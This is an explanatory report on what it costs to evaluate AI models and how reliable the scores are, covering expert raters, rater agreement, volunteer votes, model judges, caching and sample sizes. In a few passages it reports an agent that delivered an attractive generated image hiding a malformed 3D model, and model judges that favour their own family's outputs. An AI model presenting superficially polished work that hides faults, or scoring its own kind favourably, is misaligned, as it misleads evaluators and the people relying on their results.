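The ratings would take 30,000 hours, which is 15 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, and would cost $1.5 million at $50 an hour. Sixty full-time raters would need about three months. Training each of them for ten hours would add $30,000, and repeating 5% of the ratings would add $75,000. The outputs would cost only $9,600 at eight cents each.

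Each new model adds 3,000 hours and $150,000, a tenth of the original cost. Adding one model a month to keep the comparison current would cost $1.8 million a year.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The longer rating times come from the Remote Labor Index, EuroExec and GDPval. The figure of 220 items is the size of the GDPval set that experts graded.

| Change to the plan | Hours | Cost |
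|---|---|---|
| No change | 30,000 | $1.5 million |
| One rater per output | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| $14 an hour | 30,000 | $420,000 |
| 11.4 minutes per rating | 68,400 | $3.4 million |
| 50 minutes per rating | 300,000 | $15 million |
| 109 minutes per rating | 654,000 | $32.7 million |
| 220 items | 550 | $27,500 |

The minutes per rating are the riskiest part of a cost estimate to guess. They range from five to 109 in the table, a factor of more than 20, while the hourly rates worked out above differ by a factor of about three. Evaluators have little control over the minutes, because long and technical outputs take a long time to judge well. They can choose the number of items, and most expert-rated evaluations stay affordable by using fewer.

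### What expert-rated evaluations have done

The hours per model below follow from the published numbers of items, ratings and minutes.

| Evaluation | Items | Ratings per model | Time per rating | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 1,980 | over 1 hour; 109 minutes at first review | 2,000–3,600 |
| EuroExec | 413 | 826 | about 50 minutes | about 690 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | up to 720 | 11.4 minutes | up to 137 |

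GDPval is the most expensive of the three, partly because experts rated each model nine times on every task. OpenAI generated three outputs per task and had three experts compare each one with a professional's work. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues price at $86. If every review took that long, rating one model would cost about $170,000, and rating the seven models they tested would cost about $1.2 million. Later reviews of the same task are probably faster. If reviews averaged one hour, the cost would fall to about $94,000 per model. The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, and grading all of them this way would cost six times as much.

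The 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index are much cheaper to rate. Using three raters per project takes 137 hours per model, which costs less than $7,000 at $50 an hour. But most of the agents tested in 2025 failed in obvious ways, with missing parts or files that would not open, and the best completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. A 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported a best rate of 15.8% and noted that the benchmark was becoming more expensive to score. The update still used human raters because a model judge had greatly overstated the newest agents' success. In November, Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

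Quality control also takes more work as success rates rise. Mazeika and colleagues personally checked every output that raters had accepted, which meant six projects for the best agent in 2025. The same policy would mean checking 38 projects at a success rate of 15.8% and 99 at 41.3%. The cost of generating outputs has risen even faster. The average output cost $2.34 in 2025, but the 2026 update allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At that limit, all 240 projects would cost $36,000, several times the cost of rating them.

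EuroExec illustrates the difficulty of rating new models after the original raters have left. Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote its 413 questions and rated six models' responses. Two experts rated each response, and the work took more than 4,000 hours in total. The experts received a monthly stipend based on pay for early-career professionals in their countries. At $50 an hour, the same work would cost about $200,000.

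Arnal and colleagues write that adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the study, because they lose access to the experts' time. Rating a seventh model would take only about 690 hours, but new experts might be stricter or more lenient than the old ones, so the new score would reflect the change of raters as well as the model's quality. Instead of repeating the whole study, the evaluator could have the new experts also rate a sample of the old responses. If their scores were half a point lower on average for the same responses, the evaluator could raise the new model's score to compensate. This correction would be approximate, and it would not replace the experts' direct rankings of all the models.

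The study may also have been larger than its main result required. Arnal and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller sets of questions and tested the gap in rubric score between each model and the next-ranked one. With 100 questions, the typical result was significant at the 1% level for every neighbouring pair. A study of that size would have taken about 1,000 hours instead of more than 4,000. The estimate applies to these six models, and distinguishing two models closer in quality would take more questions.

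HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote criteria for a good response, and a model judge applies them, so testing a new model requires no new physician hours. Physicians also rated a large sample themselves to check the judge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each was a yes or no on a single criterion, but even at one minute apiece they would have taken about 1,000 hours. A later version for clinicians' own questions, HealthBench Professional, has only 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). OpenAI still uses direct comparisons too. For its *Improving health intelligence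 in ChatGPT*, one group of physicians wrote answers and a separate panel compared them with the models' answers.

Human-rated studies can be very large if they don't have every rater score every model on every item. Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 ratings on about 12,000 work tasks. Only five of their 41 models answered each task, and each output received about one rating. Collecting three ratings for all 41 models on every task would have required almost 1.5 million. Their design suits their question of how success changes with task length and model age. It is less suitable for ranking two particular models, because each model has only about 1,500 ratings and most pairs share few tasks.

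### What agreement between raters means

Two competent people can give the same output different ratings. The simplest measure of how often they agree is percentage agreement, the share of outputs they give the same verdict. It can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common. Raters for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was acceptable, but two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject almost everything.

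Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and said the response met the criterion 77% of the time. Two raters who said yes at random 77% of the time would disagree in 35% of cases, so kappa is a little under 0.4. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement of 71%, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. Random choices would score about 50%.

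Since kappa also falls when nearly all outputs fail, Mazeika and colleagues were right to check the verdicts directly. They reviewed 50 sampled projects and found no good work that raters had rejected. At 95% confidence, this shows only that such mistakes affected fewer than 5.8% of outputs. The best agent's score was 2.5%, so the check could not rule out a true success rate three times as high.

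For marks on a scale, researchers often report the correlation between raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from GPT-2, a very small model, and found an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts' rubric scores was 0.29. Strategic advice is harder to judge than GPT-2's answers, and the EuroExec experts were comparing long responses from strong models. The experts' checklist scores had a higher correlation, 0.52, probably because it is easier to agree on whether a plan mentions a works council than on how well it reasons.

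The correlation *r* between single raters also predicts how reliable the average of *k* raters will be:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

When *r* is 0.967, one rater is enough for almost any purpose, and adding Tiwari's other eight raises the reliability only to 0.996. When *r* is 0.29, two raters give a reliability of 0.45 and three give 0.55. Reaching 0.8 would take ten raters per response, or more than eight hours of work at 50 minutes each.

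An evaluator who needs only a model's average score can often accept unreliable individual ratings, because random errors partly cancel across items. The choice between more items and more raters then depends on their relative costs. One rating per output is riskier when individual verdicts matter, as in a search for dangerous medical advice. OpenAI asked a second set of experts to review GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings. An evaluator who collects only one rating per output also cannot measure disagreement between raters. Rating a random tenth of the outputs twice would make that possible with 10% more ratings.

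Another way to cut costs is to use a third rater only when the first two disagree. Mazeika and colleagues did this when they compared agents with each other. On these comparisons, raters gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, so the method takes an average of about 2.4 ratings per comparison instead of three. For accepting or rejecting a single agent's work, where raters agreed 94.4% of the time, the average would be fewer than 2.1.

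Before paying for more raters, an evaluator should look at why the existing ones disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians in HealthBench reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient raters were not the main problem. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer prompts would not remove most disputes. But rewriting an unclear item takes a few minutes and is done once, while an extra rater must be paid for every output.

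### When cheap raters cost more

Suppose an expert at $50 an hour judges pass or fail correctly 95% of the time, a crowd worker at $15 an hour is right 80% of the time, and each takes five minutes per item. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a true ten-point gap between two models appears as nine points in the expert's ratings and six in the crowd worker's. Detecting the six-point gap takes about (9/6)² = 2.25 times as many items as detecting the nine-point gap.

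Crowd workers are still cheaper than the expert if outputs cost almost nothing. A crowd rating costs $1.25 and an expert rating $4.17, so the 2.25 crowd ratings needed to replace one expert rating cost $2.81. But each extra rating also needs another output, so in this example the saving disappears once an output costs more than about $1.08, which is less than many agent runs cost. Hiring three crowd workers per output and taking the majority verdict would cost $3.75, nearly as much as the expert, and raise the accuracy only to about 90%.

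These figures assume that the crowd workers' errors are random and independent. If they all prefer confident writing to correct writing, a majority vote repeats the mistake. The Center for AI Safety gives an example from an architecture project. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was untextured and badly formed. A rater who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work. Finding the fault required a rater who opened the 3D file and knew what it should contain.

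An evaluator can test cheap raters before relying on them by having them and more expensive raters rate the same 100 or so outputs. The evaluator should report the cheap raters' error rate separately for each model being evaluated, as with a model judge.

### Votes from volunteers

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, obtains human ratings without paying for each one. A visitor to the website types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The visitor gets free use of the models in return. The site combines the votes into a rating for each model, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

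probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a seven-point lead wins 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split takes about 10,000 votes between the two models. Paying raters $50 an hour for 10,000 five-minute comparisons would cost about $42,000. With volunteers, the operator pays to run the site and spends $1,600 on outputs, at two per vote and eight cents each.

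In exchange, the evaluator loses control over the prompts. Visitors ask about whatever interests them, and few of their questions may resemble those that a hospital or a housing charity receives. The mix of questions also changes over time, which can change a model's rating even when the model stays the same. An evaluator who needs results for tenancy advice would have to find the relevant votes, and there may be too few.

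The evaluator also cannot choose or train volunteer raters. A tenant who asks how to recover a deposit usually doesn't know the law, and may vote for a clear but wrong answer over a correct one. The voters follow no common rubric, and because different people rarely vote on the same pair of answers, the evaluator can't compute ordinary agreement statistics. Hiding the models' names only partly protects against favouritism. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that even their paid experts might have recognised some models by their style, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Paid raters have little reason to favour a model they recognise, but volunteers may have come to the site to support one.

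Volunteer votes are therefore useful evidence of which answers a large, self-selected public prefers, but they are poor evidence of accuracy in specialised work. For that, an evaluator would learn more from a few hundred ratings by people who can check the answers.

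## The cost of automatic scoring, and how well it agrees with human raters

Automatic scoring makes it possible to rate every output of a large test set. In the earlier example, ten models tested on 12,000 items produce 120,000 outputs, and one human rating for each would cost $500,000. A program can rate them all for between about a dollar and several thousand dollars, depending mainly on how much text it reads and writes. The evaluator then has to find out how often the program's ratings match those of competent people.

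### From exact matching to several judges

Exact matching would cost $1.20 for all 120,000 outputs, at Commey's rough figure of a cent per 1,000. The main expense is setup, because someone has to write rules that accept every correct form of an answer, such as "1,000", "1000" and "one thousand", and test those rules on real outputs.

Running tests on an output costs more because it takes computer time. If each test takes two minutes on a machine that rents for 10 cents an hour, 120,000 outputs take 4,000 machine-hours and cost $400. If the test needs a GPU at $2.50 an hour, the same work costs $10,000. Tests cover only the behaviour their author thought to check, so a program can pass them all and still be insecure.

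The token formula also gives the price of a model judge. Suppose the judge's instructions, rubric and worked examples come to 3,000 tokens, a tenant's question and the model's advice add 500, and the judge writes a verdict of 150 tokens. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the judge, at standard rates, one rating costs 3.4 cents and 120,000 ratings cost $4,080. GPT-6.2 Sol would cost a quarter as much. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the price on Astra more than doubles, to 7.4 cents a rating.

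Three judges at the same price cost three times as much as one. If they return numbers, the evaluator can average them for free, but if they write reports that list errors, merging them takes another model call. Calling a third judge only when the first two disagree costs less. *LongSearchEval* did this to look for errors in the steps of long web searches. Its first two judges gave the same verdict on 83.8% of the 14,818 steps they both checked, so only 2,401 steps needed a third call. However, the third judge was the same model as one of the first two and may tend to repeat its own verdict. A different model would have been more independent.

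### Reordering the prompt to use the cache

Most of a judge's prompt is the same for every output, so caching can cut the cost considerably, but only if the fixed text comes first.

Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (October 2026) describes how the company had been losing this discount. Its judge prompts gave the instructions first, then the question and answer to be judged, then the grading criteria and examples. Since the question changed every time, the provider could never reuse the long criteria and examples after it. The instructions alone were often too short to qualify, because Microsoft's cloud service requires at least 1,024 identical tokens at the start of a prompt. Less than 1% of the prompt tokens came from the cache.

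When Microsoft moved the criteria and examples ahead of the question in its agent evaluations, the cached share of the input rose to about 70%. Cached input costs 50% to 90% less than new input, so this would cut the input bill by 35% to 63%. In the tenancy example, caching the 3,000 fixed tokens on Astra cuts the cost per rating from 3.4 cents to 1.1 cents, and the total from $4,080 to about $1,340.

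Reordering the text in a prompt can change the score a model gives, so Microsoft compared scores before and after reordering. They were identical on all 38 outputs tested, across six kinds of judge. With a sample that small, the new order could still change up to 7.6% of scores, at 95% confidence. An evaluator could repeat the check on several hundred outputs for a few dollars.

Microsoft also offers judges that score five or six criteria in one call instead of making a separate call for each, which cut input tokens by 61% to 71% in its tests. However, the score for one criterion, such as fluency, may affect the scores for the others. Scoring a sample both ways would show whether this happens.

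### When scoring is a large part of the bill

Judging becomes expensive when the judge has to read long outputs many times. In *PaperBench* (2025), where agents try to replicate research papers, the rubric breaks each paper into many small requirements, and the judge grades each one in a separate call. Every call includes the paper, the whole rubric, the requirement being graded and up to ten files from the agent's work.

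*PaperBench* measures the judge's agreement with human experts by F1, which combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judge found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a scale where a perfect judge scores 1, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59 at $8 per paper and o3-mini scored 0.83 at $66. o1-mini cost slightly more than o3-mini, at $72, but scored only 0.78. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports a cost of $830 per paper for o1 and agreement of 84%, compared with 83% for o3-mini, so one more percentage point of agreement would cost the evaluator more than 12 times as much.

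According to *PaperBench*, a human expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt. At $50 an hour, twenty hours would cost $1,000, so the o1 judge would save time but not much money. All these judges are old models, but a current one would still have to process the same long prompts for every requirement. An evaluator can save more by using a reduced version of the benchmark that grades only the code, which costs about $10 per paper with o3-mini.

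Scoring accounts for $1,131, or 38%, of the model costs in *LongSearchEval*. The budget is a high estimate at list prices, without caching discounts. About $677 of the scoring cost is for a judge model to write a rubric, divide each answer into separate items and check every item against the web pages that the agent cited. The other $454 is for tracing wrong answers back to the steps where related information appeared. An evaluator who needs only the scores could skip the tracing.

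The judge also writes a new rubric for each of the 1,600 runs, although there are only 100 tasks. Using one rubric per task would be cheaper, and every model would be scored on the same criteria.

Scoring costs about $71 per model on average, whichever model produced the outputs. This adds about a fifth to the $335 cost of collecting 100 runs from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 100 runs of GPT-6 Luna Pro cost less than $10 to collect, so scoring them costs about seven times as much as producing them.

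### Price and quality in translation

Popov and colleagues compare human and model judges on the same translations. They took 300 English passages from an annual translation competition and paired each with two Russian translations. For each of the 600 translations, three experts from a pool of 35 professional translators independently marked the errors and rated each error's severity from 1 to 5. Popov and colleagues used two of the three sets of marks as the reference and scored the third set against it, along with the marks of less qualified assessors and of the model judges. The assessors were native Russian speakers who had passed an English test but had no training in translation.

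The basic judge reads one translation per call, with short instructions and two worked examples. In a more elaborate version, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a report, and Claude merges the three. In the table, "finding errors" is F1 on a 0–100 scale, and "ranking" is the percentage of pairs in which the scorer preferred the same translation as the reference.

| Scorer | Cost per 10,000 translations | Hours | Finding errors | Ranking |
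|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional expert | $48,920 | 3,542 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Assessor, two translations side by side | $6,500 | 1,625 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Assessor, one translation at a time | $6,865 | 1,717 | 37.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $20 | – | 43.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | $60 | – | 48.5 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | $85 | – | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $345 | – | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $385 | – | 47.9 | 74.7 |
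| Three models and a merging step | $1,720 | – | 52.1 | 69.3 |

The human costs are based on low wages of about $13.80 an hour for experts and $4 for assessors. At $50 an hour, the experts would cost $177,100, or 103 times as much as the three-model judge instead of 28 times. At $15 an hour, the assessors would cost about $24,400, or 14 times as much as the judge instead of four times.

Experts cost roughly 20 times as much as the three-model judge according to the abstract, but 28 times as much according to the cost table. The costs also imply that experts earned about three and a half times as much as assessors, while their hourly wage was only about double according to the ethics statement. If experts earned $8 an hour, twice the assessors' $4, they would cost about 16 times as much as the judge. An evaluator would do better to multiply the study's hours by local wages than to rely on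 its cost figures.

Whether a judge can replace the experts depends on the task. GPT-5.4 was better than the experts at finding errors, scoring 48.7 to their 45.5, but worse at ranking translations, scoring 67.0 to their 75.3. With 300 pairs, each ranking score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 8.3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason for the gap is that a judge can find the right errors but give them the wrong weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked translations almost as well as the experts, scoring 74.7, and cost $385.

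Many evaluators cannot afford experts, so the assessors are the more relevant comparison. GPT-5.4 found errors better than the assessors did and ranked translations about as well, at little more than 1% of the cost. Cheap judges can also improve when given both translations at once. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's ranking score from 68.0 to 73.3, although Claude Opus 4.6 did not improve.

The three-model judge found the most errors but ranked less well than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The three separate reports cost $815, so merging them must account for about $905, more than half the total. Adding two more models reduced F1 from 52.1 to 50.3 because they flagged many errors that the experts had not marked.

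The judges' lead at finding errors also depends on what counts as a match. In the main results, a judge gets full credit if its marked text overlaps the expert's by even one character. Under a stricter rule that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, the experts' F1 falls to about 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 39.6 and Claude's to 36.8. The judges often marked longer stretches of text than the experts did. The extra length hardly matters for counting errors, but it does matter if an editor must see exactly which words to change.

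The low price per rating doesn't include the work of designing the judge. With GPT-5.2, F1 ranged from 27.0 to 39.3 depending on the prompt, and two well-chosen examples raised it to 44.8. Those examples came from 96 translations that several professionals had annotated together, discussing their disagreements. Examples from the competition's own, less careful annotations gave an F1 of 37.0, lower than with no examples.

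### Essays, biology and voice calls

A study from RAND, an American research organisation, also compares automatic scoring with non-expert raters. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of prompting five models to give marks on a scale. It used four sets of outputs that experts had already marked: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It measured error as the average distance from the experts' mark, as a percentage of the scale.

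The simplest method, one call with the original rubric, usually worked best. It reduced the error by up to 9 percentage points on the DNA task and up to 25 on harmful requests. These reductions are relative to weaker automatic scorers (GPT-4.1 nano and an older model trained for grading), not to human raters.

To compare GPT-4.1 with human graders, Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants mark 47 essays each and three research assistants each mark the same 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, they found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the assistants' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the essay result was statistically significant, and they calculated that the pilot was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. The assistants were also free to use AI tools. The pilot makes it plausible that a judge can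 match non-experts, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

The difference in cost is much clearer. Marking 47 essays took an assistant five hours and cost $300 at $60 an hour, while GPT-4.1 marked the same number for 19 cents. Marking the biology answers cost $240 with the assistant and 16 cents with GPT-4.1. At the $15.98 an hour that Dev and colleagues give for crowd workers, the same five hours of essay marking would cost $80, about 420 times as much as GPT-4.1. They report a ratio of 726, which does not follow from their figures.

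More elaborate prompting often made the judge worse. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 10% with the plain rubric, 24% when the prompt split the rubric into smaller criteria, and 44% when a model had rewritten the rubric. The error was 47% when software had tuned the prompt on artificial examples. Popov and colleagues got better results by adding examples, probably because professionals had written those examples and agreed on them. An evaluator should start with the plain rubric and keep an addition only if it improves agreement with human ratings.

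The audio judge described earlier costs a few dollars a week and replaces about 35 hours of human rating. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* puts the saving at roughly a hundredfold, even if people still rate the two least reliable of its eight criteria and spot-check 10% of the rest. That cannot be right if three people still rate each recording. If rating time is proportional to the number of criteria, the two criteria would take almost nine hours a week and the spot-check more than two and a half. That leaves about 11 hours of human work, so the saving would be about threefold. In practice it would be smaller, because a rater has to listen to the whole recording even to judge two criteria.

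### Errors that a low price can hide

A judge may give longer answers higher scores and so reward a model for padding. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested how much this mattered for a judge that scored news summaries from 16 systems. The judge's scores rose with length, but removing this effect lowered the share of score variation explained by the choice of system only from 39.5% to 36.9%, so most of the differences between systems remained. An evaluator can make the same check by comparing models on outputs of similar length.

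Judges may also favour models from their own family. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited in *LongSearchEval*, found that models recognise and favour their own outputs. *LongSearchEval* uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to verify answers from 16 models, including two from DeepSeek. The judge does not see the models' names, but it might still recognise a familiar style. The risk is lower than when judging writing quality, because the judge checks facts against web pages. The paper's human audit covered 200 responses, or about 12 per model, which is too few to detect a modest preference. Using a judge from a family outside the comparison avoids the problem.

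In side-by-side comparisons, the order of the outputs can affect the verdict. If a judge picks the first output 60% of the time, and model A always comes first, A will appear to beat an equally good model by 60 to 40. Running every comparison in both orders removes this advantage but doubles the cost. Popov and colleagues found no significant effect of order, while *Reliability without Validity* found severe position bias in two commercial judges. The evaluator therefore has to test the judge and prompt being used for position bias, which takes only a few hundred comparisons.

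Scores can also change because the judge has changed. The audio study first used Gemini 2.5 Flash and then ran the same recordings through Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The newer model ranked the recordings about as well, but its scores for audio clarity averaged 1.5 points below the human mean on a five-point scale. A team that switched judges between two releases would have seen scores fall sharply even if quality had not changed. To avoid this, evaluators should use a fixed version of the judge. If the provider withdraws that version, they should rescore the old outputs with its replacement. In the tenancy example, rescoring all 120,000 outputs would cost about $1,340 with caching.

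Good agreement with human raters on one task is weak evidence of good agreement on another. In the RAND study, all five models had errors of 12% to 14% on essays with the plain rubric, but on biology GPT-4.1's error was 12% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 26%. Even within one task, a judge can miss a particular kind of fault. When the audio study distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound, the average human score for audio clarity fell by at least a point on all eight, but the judge's score did not fall that far on any of them.

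### The defence that people disagree too

People also make mistakes and disagree, so perfect agreement with them is an unreasonable standard for a model judge. Defenders of model judges argue that if a judge agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other, it is as good as another rater and far cheaper. The audio study makes this argument when it treats its judge as a possible fourth rater.

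*LongSearchEval* offers good evidence in favour of automatic scoring. A human reviewer checked 946 items from the agents' answers and reached the same verdict as the automatic judge on 94.5%. A second reviewer checked 172 of them and agreed with the first on 93.0%. The judge passed 21 items that the first reviewer failed and failed 22 that the reviewer passed, so the average score was less than a point higher with the judge than with the reviewer. The task suits an automatic judge because the evidence is on the cited page, where both people and models can look for it.

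The defence is much weaker when the human raters barely agree. On speech clarity, the audio study found an average correlation of 0.01 between human raters and 0.08 between the judge and the raters. The judge met the standard of agreeing with the raters at least as well as they agreed with each other, but random scores would have come close to meeting it too. Most of the conversations were good and the raters gave them high marks, so there was little real variation to detect. An evaluator needs to know that the human raters can tell good outputs from bad ones before relying on the comparison.

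Raters with equal agreement rates can also make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose three people and a judge each misjudge 10% of outputs. If the people's mistakes are independent, a majority vote of the three is wrong less than 3% of the time. But if the judge's mistakes all involve confident but false legal advice, asking it three times would not help, and a model that often gives such advice would score too well. The distorted recordings are a real example, because the average human score fell for every one and the judge missed them all.

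The defence also assumes that it doesn't matter which people disagree. Narayanan tested this on 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowd workers' ratings. One crowd worker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. But their ratings, unlike the experts', hardly varied with the system that had written the summary. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did.

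A judge validated only against this crowd would have looked useless, and a judge that agreed well with the crowd would have been little help in choosing a system. With larger judges from the same family, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowd did not rise. The study covers one older dataset and one family of judges, and the experts, unlike the crowd, could see one another's first scores before giving their final ones. The study cannot show which group was right, but it shows that "agreement with humans" means little unless the evaluator states who the humans were.

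### What it costs to validate a judge

Checking a judge against human ratings can cost far more than running it. Popov and colleagues needed 1,800 expert ratings for their 600 translations. At their rates, that would take about 640 hours and cost $8,800. The GPT-5.4 judge can rate 10,000 translations for $85. In the audio study, three people gave 5,016 scores to 209 recordings, which took 63 to 84 hours at six to eight minutes per person per recording.

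An evaluator with a narrower question can spend less. In the tenancy example, two experts could each rate 100 outputs from each of the ten models. At five minutes a rating and $50 an hour, the 2,000 ratings would take 167 hours and cost $8,333. Adding $1,340 for the cached judge brings the total to $9,673, about 2% of the cost of having one person rate everything. The second expert is worth the money because the experts' agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge.

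The saving shrinks in a small evaluation. Having one expert rate 200 outputs from each of two models once would cost $1,667. Having the expert rate half of them to validate a judge would cost $833, so the judge could save at most $833. If the evaluator will not use the judge again, having the expert rate everything may be simpler.

A sample of 100 outputs per model will reveal only large problems. If the judge matches the expert on 90% of them, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and the judge's error rates on two models would have to differ by more than about eight points to stand out from chance. A smaller difference could still reverse the ranking of two similar models, so the evaluator should also count how often the judge is too generous and how often it is too strict with each model. These counts can also be used to correct the judge's average statistically.

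The people who validate the judge must not see its verdicts before giving their own ratings. Popov and colleagues had experts mark errors, then showed them the three-model judge's reports and let them revise. The number of errors they marked rose from 5.6 to 7.0 per translation, and the average accuracy score they gave fell from 76.6 to 72.3 out of 100. The reports may have helped them notice real errors, but ratings made this way would exaggerate the judge's agreement with independent experts.

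Evaluators can reuse human ratings when the judge changes. Running a new judge on 1,000 outputs that people have already rated would cost about $11 at the cached price and would reveal a shift like the one in the audio scores. Evaluators need new human ratings when the outputs change. The Center for AI Safety found that its model judge greatly overstated the success of the newest agents on freelance projects, so a judge that was accurate on last year's models still needs to be checked against human ratings of outputs from this year's models.

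## How many test items a result needs

The number of test items needed to measure how often one model succeeds depends on how precise the score must be. Choosing between two models can take many thousands of items, depending mainly on how close the models are in performance. An evaluator can estimate both numbers before paying for a full set of outputs.

### Reporting one model's score

To measure a pass rate *p* with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *m*, an evaluator needs

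*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

items drawn at random. A pass rate near 50% needs the most items: about 1,070 for an interval of ±3 points and about 9,600 for ±1 point. An interval of ±1.5 points takes about 4,270, four times as many as ±3 points. With outputs at eight cents and one five-minute expert rating per output at $50 an hour, ±3 points costs about $4,500, ±1.5 points $18,100 and ±1 point $40,800.

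At a pass rate of 90%, a margin of ±3 points requires only about 380 items. But the interval for the failure rate is then 7% to 13%, which may be too wide for someone who cares mainly about failures. If items are scored on a scale rather than pass/fail, the variance of the scores replaces *p*(1 − *p*).

Fewer items are enough if the evaluator only wants to estimate the score on a fixed benchmark. For a benchmark of 2,000 items, a random sample of 700 estimates the full score to within ±3 points, because the sample already contains about a third of the benchmark.

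### Two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the items that both pass or both fail don't help to show which model is better. Suppose each item counts as +1 if only model A passes, −1 if only model B passes, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap *d* between the pass rates. The average of their squares is *q*, the share of items on which the models differ. The variance of the measured gap is therefore

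(*q* − *d*²) / *n*.

Suppose model A's true pass rate is 70% and model B's is 65%. If they answer separate sets of *n* items, the variance of the measured gap is about 0.44/*n*. If they answer the same *n* items and exactly one of them passes on 20% of those items, the variance is about 0.20/*n*, so the evaluator needs less than half as many items for the same precision.

To plan a comparison, the evaluator also has to choose two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference between models that are equally good. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a true gap of the chosen size. With these values, the number of items is

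*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*².

| Share of items on which the models differ | 5-point gap | 3-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 860 | 1,950 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 620 | 1,740 | 3,920 | 15,690 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 3,480 | 7,840 | 31,390 |

At the prices above, and with *q* at 20%, detecting a five-point gap costs about $5,300 for the two models, and detecting a two-point gap costs $33,300. A model judge is much cheaper, but the number of items needed then depends on the gap measured using the judge's scores. If the judge's mistakes shrink a true five-point gap to three points, the three-point column applies.

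An evaluator can estimate *q* from a trial run or, without one, use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the variance for a pair was close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance for one model on its own. By this rule, *q* is about 21% for two models that each pass about 70% of items. The rule is less reliable on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing, and it applies only to tests that mark answers right or wrong.

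Similar systems can differ on far fewer items. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark in twelve languages, the top five fine-tuned systems differed on an average of 3.6% of items, or about 12. The smallest gap the test could reliably detect, at a stricter significance level of 1%, was 3.6 points. To produce a gap that large, nearly all the disagreements would have to favour the same system. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points, too small for the test to detect reliably.

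The minimum detectable difference is the gap used in planning, but a smaller measured gap can still be significant. With 620 items and *q* at 20%, a measured gap of about 3.5 points is significant. A true gap of five points, the minimum detectable difference here, will produce a significant result about 80% of the time, and a true gap of 3.5 points about half the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes effects below the minimum as "more often missed than found", which is slightly too pessimistic because true gaps between about 3.5 and five points are found more often than missed.

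### Items that share a source

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. In many benchmarks they are not, because several questions are about the same passage or are versions of the same problem. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

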